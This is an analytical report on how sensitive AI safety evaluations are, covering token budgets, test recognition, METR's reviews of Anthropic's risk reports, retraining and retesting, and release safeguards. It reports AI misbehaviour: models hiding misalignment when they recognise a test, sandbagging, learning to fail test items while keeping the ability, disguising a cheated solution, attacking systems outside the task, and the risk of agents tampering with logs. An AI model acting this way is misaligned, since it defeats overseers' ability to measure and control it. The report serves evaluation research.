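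Suppose the runs initially cost $10,000 and each doubling of the token budget adds three percentage points of sensitivity, worth $1.35 million. The eighth doubling would bring spending to 256 times the original budget. It would add $1.28 million to the bill and still pay for itself, but the ninth would not. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average even with the 50-million-token limit, so a developer will usually run out of time before it runs out of money for tokens. Outside testers have less control over how much time they get, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some said they were getting far less time before release.

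A sensitivity estimated last year may be too high for this year's model. At a prior of 0.2, a developer that still assumes the base-case sensitivity of 0.8 expects the test to be worth 36. But if the new model's ability mostly appears beyond the old token limit, so that sensitivity has dropped to 0.5, acting on the result loses 18 on average.

Borrowing another organisation's figure is also risky, because evaluators often don't publish their token limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

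### When users spend more than the evaluator

The developer sets the budget for its test but has much less control over what users spend after release. A criminal group or a government may pay for longer runs than the evaluator did. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford larger budgets.

Better tools can have the same effect as a larger budget. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that new agent software matched a rival system's best result on a program-optimisation task using 68 million tokens instead of 986 million. If an evaluator tested with the older software, a user with the newer software would in effect have more than 14 times the evaluator's budget.

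The developer therefore has to judge whether a model is dangerous under the conditions in which people will use it. The developer should state how much a plausible user could spend, which tools they could have and how many attempts they could make, and then ask whether the model could cause the harm in question under those conditions. Brown similarly argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers' frameworks for preparing for dangerous capabilities should account for realistic high-compute use.

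This definition can change the prior and the release loss as well as the sensitivity. More models count as dangerous if users can spend more, so the prior rises. But fewer people can afford a capability that costs $1 million per successful attack than one that costs $100, which may reduce the loss. Irregular's measure of cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, can help a developer judge who could afford the capability.

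In the base case, the definition of danger can change the developer's decision. Suppose that 5 per cent of models are dangerous at the evaluator's token budget and some others are dangerous only when people use more tokens. The test can't distinguish this second group from safe models, so it flags only 10 per cent of them. If they make up more than 8.5 per cent of all models like this one, the probability of danger after a clean result is above 10 per cent, and the developer should withhold the model even if it passes.

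### An earlier model of missed thresholds

Bova and colleagues had already described in 2024 how a test can miss the most capable systems. On their scale of danger, if r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u, the probability of detecting that a system at level y has crossed a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and r is 0.5 throughout. A system at level 10 goes undetected about 8 per cent of the time. If the evaluator has few tests for the highest levels, so that r drops to 0.1 above level 6, the same system goes undetected about 41 per cent of the time.

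The model also gives the average delay in detection. If danger rises by one level each period and r stays at 0.5, the evaluator detects the crossing 1.5 periods late on average, counting only the cases where it detects the crossing at all. With r at 2, the average lag is half a period. Bova and colleagues warn that competition between developers can cut investment in tests for severe dangers, which would make both problems worse.

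They couldn't estimate r from real evaluations, and their model assumes no false alarms. The model also treats sensitivity as a property of the test suite and has no separate term for how much compute each run gets.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses data from METR to estimate that testing a model on a task costs roughly twice as much when the task takes a human twice as long. The paper then simulates evaluators who can't afford every task and drop the hardest ones first. Evaluators who judged models by a weighted success rate detected a dangerous level of ability late or not at all, while those who fitted a curve of success against task length detected it on time even with large budget cuts.

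That remedy depends on the shape of the curve, which Bova held fixed in the simulations. He also assumed that the tasks the evaluators kept gave accurate results. AISI's work shows how a token limit can undermine this assumption. A model may fail a long task only because it runs out of tokens, and a curve fitted to such failures will underestimate its ability. AISI also measured how the error changes with the budget and across model generations, which neither of the earlier papers did.

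### Safety margins

A developer can allow for users with larger token budgets than the evaluator's by leaving a safety margin, withholding a model before it reaches a dangerous level. In the second illustration above, moving the threshold from 5 to 4 cuts the chance of missing a system at level 10 from 41 to 25 per cent. The margin has no downside there only because the illustration leaves out false alarms. In practice, the developer will also withhold some models that would have been safe. With base-case figures, a margin that adds 10 percentage points of sensitivity is worth having only if it adds fewer than about 4.7 points to the false-alarm rate.

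A developer can also test with a larger budget than it expects users to have. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much compute at run time to perform equally well. If that holds for the capability being tested, giving today's model 25 times the usual budget roughly shows what a model trained with ten times the compute could do. But the ratio varies between tasks, and larger models have a greater advantage on the long, hard tasks that matter most here, so the test could still understate what the next model can do.

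A margin should be larger when results are still improving at the token limit. METR (2026) similarly notes that a score at one reasonable budget is enough if scores have levelled off, but not if returns to spending remain high. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra computing still lets a model solve new tasks. Until scores level off, a clean result shows only that the model failed at the budgets tested.

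### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Evaluators could avoid much of the cost of long runs if they could predict the results from short ones. The simplest method is to plot success against the logarithm of the budget and extend the line. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested this relationship for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but after an initial steep rise, each tenfold increase in budget produced a smaller gain. A line drawn through the steep part would therefore overestimate ability at large budgets.

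Forecasts from short runs can also be too low. On four software tasks in *Stateless Language Agents*, the new scaffold trailed its strongest rival when both had a quarter of the token budget, but led on all four at the full budget. An evaluator who chose a scaffold from the short runs would have picked the wrong one. A model may also plan differently when it expects a longer run, so METR cautions that the early part of a long run isn't necessarily comparable with a separate short run.

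*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats unfinished runs more carefully, counting a run that stops early as one whose finishing time is unknown rather than as proof that the agent can't do the task. Its method predicts an upper bound on the steps or tokens an agent needs to complete a task, and continues only some runs to keep within an average budget. This should help with tasks that agents usually finish eventually, but the method has little data on a dangerous capability that no run has yet shown.

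Developers can make a rougher check using human task times, without a successful run from the new model. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that week-long tasks take billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and newer models may need fewer tokens. But if the feared attack would take an expert a week, failure within 2.5 million tokens is almost no evidence that the model can't carry it out. The developer should then either pay for much longer runs or make the release decision without that test.

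## Models that recognise a test: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A larger token budget doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This matters most for misalignment tests, which look for signs that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, because a model with such aims may have a reason to hide them. It also matters for capability tests, since a model can fail a task it is able to do. In October 2026, METR reviewed an argument by Anthropic that relies on both kinds of test.

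### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. One section estimates the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe, for example by tampering with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on them.

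Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company raised the rating in August because its models had attacked outside systems during testing.

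In its August argument, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills a model would need to misbehave without anyone noticing. The April update considered several such skills, including keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that don't show in the model's written output. Anthropic also claims that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If a model did have such hidden misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claims about the models' capabilities and alignment.

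### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

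The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not repeat its measurements. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

METR didn't assume that the misalignment tests were sensitive enough for a clean result to be conclusive. It relied more on the evidence that the models lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe, whatever their aims. But that evidence comes from tests whose sensitivity is also uncertain. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has strong covert capabilities, and its capability test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1. A clean result lowers that chance to about 5 per cent if the test's sensitivity is 0.9, but only to 19 per cent if it is 0.5.

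Capability tests are also becoming less able to measure the best models. The Decoder reported that METR had reached the limits of its method with Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

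METR later reviewed the section on automated research, this time with far more access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that they hadn't. This disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic underestimated covert capabilities, because speeding up research is a different ability from hiding misbehaviour. But Anthropic does list the possibility that it underestimated them among the limitations of its argument.

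### When the result is partly the model's response

METR had raised the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

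Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't undermine the assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. A more capable model may be more reliable, so that reason for trusting a behavioural test may not apply to it.

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found signs of evaluation awareness in some runs of its behaviour audits. It cited earlier work, including its own from 2025 and a 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo, a testing organisation. For its main case studies, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model didn't mention being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. In its August risk report, Anthropic also warns that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

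This difficulty is rare in medicine. A blood test measures something that the patient can't change at will, whereas a behavioural test measures what the model does, which can depend on whether it recognises the test. Suppose a test flags a share s₀ of the dangerous models that don't recognise it, and a share r of dangerous models recognise it and always behave well as a result. The test's sensitivity is then

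s = (1 − r)s₀.

If s₀ is 0.9 and r is 0.3, sensitivity is 0.63. The developer can't work out r from clean results, because a dangerous model that silently recognises the test produces the same transcript as a safe one. Repeating the test may not help either, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

On capability tests, the corresponding problem is deliberate underperformance, which researchers have shown can hide an ability in models trained for the purpose.

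A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse. In the testing incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation. If a model attacks a system only because it thinks the system is simulated, the test may make the model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. The evaluator therefore can't assume that every result understates the danger.

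### If the test misses the worst models

A model capable of the most serious harm may also be better at recognising a test, so the table splits the base case's 5 per cent chance of danger into mild and severe danger. The figures are illustrative, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Mild danger | Severe danger |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Release loss | 500 | 2,500 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.4 |
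| Expected loss without the test | 20 | 25 |
| Expected loss the test avoids | 18 | 10 |
| Expected loss that remains | 2 | 15 |

As in the base case, the test flags an average of 80 per cent of dangerous models, and a dangerous model causes an average loss of 900. The false-alarm rate is also unchanged, so the developer still loses 9.5 by withholding safe models. But the test is now worth 18 + 10 − 9.5 = 18.5, down from 26.5.

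The value falls because the test misses more of the models that would do the most harm. Of 1,000 models, it still clears 10 dangerous ones, but 6 of those are now severe. The probability of danger after a clean result is still 1.2 per cent, but the expected loss from the dangerous models the test clears rises from 9 to 17, so a developer that looks only at the probability won't notice the change.

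In general, if s̄ and L̄ are the average sensitivity and average loss among dangerous models, the value of the test to a developer that would otherwise release is

EVSI = p[s̄L̄ + cov(s, L)] − (1 − p)fB,

or zero if that is negative. The covariance, cov(s, L), is negative when sensitivity falls as the loss rises. Here it is −160, which multiplied by 0.05 gives the drop of 8.

That drop is enough to reverse the decision to test. Running costs and delay total about 19.2 in the base case, so the net value falls from 7.3 to about −0.7. The test would have to catch at least 43 per cent of severe models to cover its costs.

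The effect is much larger for a developer that needs a clean result before it will release. If the prior is 0.2, with mild danger still four times as likely as severe danger, the value of the test falls from 36 to 4. The test is worth nothing if it catches fewer than 36 per cent of severely dangerous models. A developer that still assumed a sensitivity of 0.8 for both kinds of danger would release after a clean result anyway, and would lose 26 on average by doing so if the actual sensitivity to severe danger were 0.1.

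Nobody has measured how sensitivity varies with severity in real models, and it could rise instead, because drastic actions may leave more traces than small ones. If the test caught 95 per cent of severe models and about 76 per cent of mild ones, the average would still be 0.8, but the base-case value would rise to 29.5. The developer therefore needs evidence specifically about severe cases. Examples of mild misbehaviour are probably easier to collect, so a sensitivity estimated from known cases will mostly describe mild cases.

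### Looking for evidence beyond behaviour

Developers can get around the problem by examining the model's training or internal workings, which may be harder to disguise than its behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed training environments and monitored training data. Such a review can find rewards for cheating or deception even if the model behaves well in tests. But the evidence is only moderately strong. In August, Anthropic called it "somewhat unlikely" that the training of its newest models had produced hidden, pervasive misalignment.

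Anthropic reaches its overall judgement of "very unlikely" by combining this evidence with three other arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the alignment assessment. But the arguments from earlier models and the alignment assessment depend at least partly on observed behaviour, so both could be weakened at once if models recognised tests without anyone noticing.

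Work on a model's internals has at least backed up findings from its behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A summary of the report describes a case from an Anthropic system card in which an agent widened a confidence interval to make a cheated solution look plausible, and evidence from inside the model supported that interpretation. This confirmation is useful, but the misbehaviour was already visible, so the case doesn't show how often the same methods would find a problem that left no trace in the transcript.

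The model's written reasoning is less independent of its behaviour than its internals are. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz highlights how much Anthropic's training exposed that reasoning to grading. If graders reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

Even an imperfect check of a model's internals could be valuable if it caught severe cases. In the split base case, a check that caught half of the severe models missed by the behavioural test would avoid another $7.5 million of expected loss. That would be its value before costs if it raised no false alarms. False alarms would reduce this value, and the check would be worth nothing if it wrongly flagged more than about 9 per cent of the safe models that had passed the first test.

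### Measuring sensitivity on reference models

A developer could also use reference models to estimate an evaluation's sensitivity to severe danger in particular. Anthropic included exercises with such models in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

For example, suppose the test's sensitivity to severe danger is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1. The average is 0.4, so with a prior of 0.2 the test is again worth 4. A developer that learned the true sensitivity would use the test if the figure were 0.7, making the test worth 34. If the figure were 0.1, it would withhold the model without using the test, which would then be worth 0. The average of these two values is 17, so learning the sensitivity is worth an extra 13 before costs, over three times as much as the uncalibrated test.

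This works only if the reference models recognise the test about as readily as the real model does. The developer should therefore check how sensitivity changes between weaker and stronger reference models, and be wary of a high average if sensitivity falls as the models become more capable.

### Do present models hide enough for this to matter?

There is good evidence that current models are poor at hiding what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, points out that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' written reasoning, logs and other records. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it assessed. These incidents involved serious actions in real systems, so they are better evidence than a harmless exercise. But people can study only the incidents they find, so they would miss any that a model concealed skilfully.

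METR also said in March that it would have been less confident in its low estimate of the risk if Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have this evidence yet, and a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about a model that would cause harm only in rare circumstances.

A very low probability of severe danger is a reason to release the model, but it doesn't make the test more useful. Suppose the probability is 0.002 instead of 0.01, with everything else in the split example unchanged. The expected loss from severe models that the test misses falls from $15 million to $3 million. The value of the test also falls, to about $10.4 million, well below its cost. The developer should then release the model without running the test, relying on the evidence that made 0.002 a reasonable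 estimate. If that evidence consists mainly of capability tests, the developer needs to know how sensitive those tests are before it relies on the estimate for a stronger model.

The evidence from logs could also weaken. Rein warns that monitoring an agent only helps if the agent can't interfere with the monitoring, and recommends protecting the systems that record and display the agent's actions as security-critical infrastructure.

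## When the system changes after the test: a deployed interview agent

Even a test that no model can recognise describes the system only on the day of the test. Developers keep training models, giving them new tools and updating them while people are using them. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito estimate how quickly test results went out of date for Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1.

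Zara was tested after deployment, and the firm could repair it while it stayed in service, whereas a developer with an unreleased model has to decide whether to release it. Zhang and Esposito's numbers therefore don't apply to pre-release tests, but much of their reasoning does. A developer still has to know whether a new score reflects a change in the model or in the graders, how much the model has changed since the test, and what to do about the result.

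### Scores that changed with the reviewer

Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They rated nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. The firm updated the live agent three times in this period. One reviewer scored part of every batch, and another joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. This overlap let Zhang and Esposito distinguish differences in the reviewers' strictness from changes in the agent.

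The new reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on the combined index. The average raw score therefore hardly changed, although the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations once they adjusted for who was scoring. The new reviewer flagged fewer critical failures, however, so no single correction would have worked for every measure.

A developer that retests a model with a new version of its AI grader faces the same problem, because a more lenient grader can make an ineffective repair look successful. The developer should have the old and new graders score some of the same transcripts.

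### How long a result stays useful

Zhang and Esposito treat the agent's reliability as a hidden quantity that moves by a random amount each week. The variance of the firm's estimate is P just after a test and grows by q a week. If D is the smallest change that matters to the firm, a result stops being useful after

(D² − P)/q weeks.

They set D at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change in the index around any of the three updates. The agent's movement that the firm's log of updates didn't explain had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week. With these values, the firm could no longer tell after about five weeks whether a change as large as D had happened.

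The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate the rate of movement well. The formula also assumes steady drift, but the index moved in a few jumps. The largest came in late May, seven weeks after the latest update to the live agent. If the calculation leaves out that jump as well as the updates, the remaining data are consistent with no drift.

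The researchers couldn't tell what caused the jump. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the vendor may have altered its model without changing the name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. Five weeks is therefore a poor guide to how long results stay valid for other systems, but the jump does suggest that a log of updates isn't enough to show that a result still holds.

A developer can instead retest after particular changes. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing again after a major update, or when a model gains new tools, a longer context window or fine-tuning access for users. It also suggests retesting when outsiders release better agent software or find new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

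### How often to test

Zhang and Esposito also derive a rule for regular testing. If a batch costs c and the firm tests every h weeks, testing costs c/h a week. Between tests, drift adds an average of qh/2 to the variance of the firm's estimate. If each unit of variance costs the firm κ a week in poor decisions, the total is lowest when

h = √(2c/(κq)).

The firm should therefore test twice as often if the agent drifts four times as fast, and half as often if a batch costs four times as much. The formula is approximate and works when sampling error is small compared with the drift between tests.

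The researchers didn't calculate the best testing interval for Zara because they didn't know κ. But the firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight, and from that we can use the formula to work out how much errors would have to cost to justify a given interval. Testing every fortnight would be best if misjudging the agent by 0.2 standard deviations cost the firm nearly $10,000 a week. If it cost a quarter as much, testing every four weeks would be best.

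### A result needs a decision that depends on it

A test is worthless if no result would change the decision, and the paper's first proposition extends this rule to repairs. If the firm would make the same repairs whatever the result, the evaluation adds cost without changing the agent's reliability.

The test's value also depends on how many repairs the firm can make. In one of the paper's examples, exactly one of two faults will cause a loss of 10, and fixing either fault costs 1. A firm that can fix both gains 8 without a test and 9 with one, so the information is worth 1. A firm that can fix only one gains 4 on average if it guesses and 9 if it knows which to fix, so the information is worth 5.

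It is unclear how much the firm used the evaluation results. Findings arrived every fortnight, but the live agent changed only three times. The firm cited no evaluation findings in its change log, and code changes were no more common in the week after reviewers finished a batch than would be expected by chance. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But the firm evaluated the agent throughout, so nobody can say how ticket numbers would have changed without the programme.

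OpenAI applied the same principle when it updated two of its models in August. It uses three tests of biological design to help decide whether a model has reached OpenAI's highest risk level, and a majority must exceed their thresholds. Two results were already below theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company skipped the third test because its result "could not change the overall determination". The result might still have helped with another decision, such as how strong to make the safeguards.

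### Retraining after a flag

Developers often respond to a bad result by retraining the model to remove the problem, then releasing it. In the illustrative base case, suppose retraining costs 10 (in millions of dollars, like the figures below) and removes the danger with probability r. The developer retrains every flagged model, at an expected cost of 0.135 × 10 = 1.35. It keeps the release gain on safe models that the test flagged by mistake. Of the 4 per cent of models that are dangerous and flagged, it turns a share r from a loss of 900 into a gain of 100. Compared with releasing every model untested, the test is therefore worth

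0.04 × 1,000 × r − 1.35 = 40r − 1.35.

If r is 0.9, that comes to 34.65, compared with 26.5 for withholding flagged models. If r is zero, the developer loses 1.35, because it pays for retraining and then releases the same dangerous models. Retraining beats withholding only if r is above about 0.70.

These figures leave out the cost of delay, which applies when a model is retrained and released late but not when it is withheld. With that cost included, r has to be above about 0.77 for the base case's two-week test, and above about 0.84 if retraining takes another two weeks.

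Retraining can also create new faults. Around Zara's April update, the combined index improved by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may explain some of those failures. Even so, a developer should check for new problems as well as the one it meant to fix.

### Why a retest may not reveal whether the repair worked

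The obvious safeguard is to test the model again after retraining. Suppose s′ is the probability that the retest flags a model that is still dangerous. A dangerous model that goes through retraining then passes with probability

r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − s′).

If s′ is still 0.8, the chance of passing rises from 20 per cent when retraining never works to 90 per cent when it always does, so a pass is good evidence that retraining worked. But if the developer has trained the model on the test's own questions, the model may learn to get those questions wrong while keeping the ability. If s′ falls to 0.1, the same as the false-alarm rate, the model passes 90 per cent of the time however often retraining works, so a pass is no evidence that it worked.

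The table shows the value of the original test under each response to a flag, before subtracting the cost of the retest and any delay. A held-out retest uses tasks that played no part in the retraining. The calculation assumes that this retest has the base-case error rates and that its errors are independent of the first test's.

| r | Withhold | Retrain and release | Retrain, release if a held-out retest is clean | Retrain, release if a compromised retest is clean |
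|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | −1.35 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 18.65 | 31.9 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 26.5 | 34.65 | 36.2 | 33.7 |

The held-out retest is most useful when the developer doesn't know whether retraining works. A developer that knew r was 0.9 would gain only about 1.6 from a two-week retest, which would cost about 2.6 in running expenses and delay. The compromised retest is dangerous because the developer may believe it is in the fourth column when it is in the fifth.

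Research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, shows how hard it is to confirm that a model has lost a capability. *Position* (2026) warns that researchers can mistake suppressed answers for removed knowledge. It recommends testing the model on held-out tasks that need the same ability but reuse none of the original prompts, and comparing it with a model retrained without the data in question. If harmless fine-tuning brings the ability back in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, the unlearned model had kept it in a hidden form.

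Even that check can depend on how the evaluator scores the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) fine-tuned models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous biology, then gave them a multiple-choice test. The models tended to recover their original accuracy when the researchers scored the most probable answer letter, but some did not when the researchers scored the full text of each answer instead. A developer could report success or failure for the same repair by choosing between the two methods.

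A retest should look beyond the original checklist. In Zara's pre-release channel, where the firm tried changes before making them live, one reviewer's overall rating of the agent fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 between May and early July, while the checklist scores hardly changed. The faulty version never reached real candidates, but the records don't show whether the reviewer's ratings led engineers to undo the changes.

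### Limiting the number of attempts

A developer that keeps retraining and retesting will eventually get a clean result by chance. Suppose retraining never works and the retests' errors are independent. A dangerous model then has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three retests, and an 89 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

If the developer allows one retest, the original test is worth 26.5 in the base case, the same as if the developer withheld every flagged model. Allowing two retests reduces the value to 21.2, and allowing four reduces it to 12.5. With no limit, the developer eventually releases every model and loses about 3.1 on retraining. Even if each round of retraining works half the time, allowing a second retest adds only 0.04, before accounting for any delay.

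The developer should therefore fix the limit before the first test, when it doesn't yet have a flagged model it is eager to release. It should also report how many attempts it made, since a clean result on the fifth attempt is much weaker evidence than one on the first. AISI recommends similar discipline for results and aims to define in advance which ones count as crossing a threshold. It also keeps elicitation tasks separate from those in the final test, because tuning on the test's own tasks can make a model look more capable than it is.

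### Held-out tests in practice

OpenAI ran held-out tests after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It took some of the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark involved in the incident and planted decoy targets outside the assigned task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training but didn't train GPT-6 Astra on such decoys. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

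OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two kinds of decoy doesn't show that the model would respect limits elsewhere, and AISI's test supports this. In simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so its behaviour in real systems could differ. But the result shows the value of having someone else write the retest, because a developer's own held-out test may still resemble the problem the developer has just worked on.

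### Testing one version and releasing another

A result can also be out of date on release day if the developer tested an earlier checkpoint. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and couldn't complete another, called "Cooling Tower". AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, which completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. But if the developer had chosen completing Cooling Tower as its danger threshold, only the newer checkpoint would have crossed it.

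The two versions also confused outside observers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some published comparisons had used the early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was much stronger.

Testing a version other than the released one goes back at least to OpenAI's o1 in 2024. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an explanation that OpenAI had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results from a near-final checkpoint. Outside testers may have even less choice of version. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results from the released version unless it states otherwise, but the outside evaluators who tested the model's refusals had only an early snapshot.

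Whether an early test is good enough depends on the chance that the remaining training will make a safe model dangerous. In the base case, each percentage point of that chance adds about 6 to the value of testing the final version rather than the early one. But waiting two weeks for the final test costs about 18 in expected delay, so if the early test causes no delay, the final test is better only when the chance is above about 3 per cent.

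The developer therefore needs evidence about what changed between the two versions. For its August update, OpenAI ran its hacking tests on near-final checkpoints and said it had added no new training designed to improve hacking before launch. That is useful evidence, though general training can also improve hacking. OpenAI didn't rerun its tests of whether the model could speed up AI research. It relied on July's finding that the previous version was below the threshold, because the new one scored similarly on several tests of general intelligence.

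A developer can also run the full test early and repeat a small part of it on the final version. AISI's lightest automated tests take a few days, and surprising results can trigger deeper testing. In the base case, the delay from a three-day check costs at most 4.5, compared with 21 for repeating the whole test.

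## Adding safeguards instead of settling the question: Claude Opus 4

In most of the cases so far, the developer could either release the model or withhold it. Anthropic used a third option in May 2025, when it hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It released the model with the protections that such a capability would require.

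Anthropic calls these protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Filters block help with making such weapons, and stronger security makes it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains the rule behind the decision. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needs stronger protections if it has reached a capability threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that it is far enough below one. Under this precautionary classification, the developer treats an inconclusive result as if the model had reached the threshold.

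Anthropic had largely decided to add safeguards before it had the evaluation results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had established the need. It wanted to have the protections ready, and to start improving them, before they were required.

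### What the tests found

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Few developers ran such trials at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

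The control group scored 25 per cent on average (± 13 points), and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent (± 13), or 2.53 times as much. The group with Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 42 per cent (± 11), or 1.70 times as much. All the participants still made critical errors.

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower threshold, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. This caution was reasonable because the groups were small, and the ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had scored 22.5 per cent instead of 25.

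The other main biology tests gave mixed results:

| Evaluation | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts each | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
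| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A complete, working design for at least one pathogen | None |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

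Most of these are what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. Like HonestCyberEval, the cheap hacking test, they give strong evidence only if the model fails. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer needs harder tests, usually with human participants. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and a pass doesn't settle whether they have crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that determining a model's status also takes longer as it approaches a threshold, which makes delay more expensive.

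Anthropic did use the results in deciding that Opus 4 didn't need the next level of protection, ASL-4, and that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3.

### Did the evidence support the conclusions?

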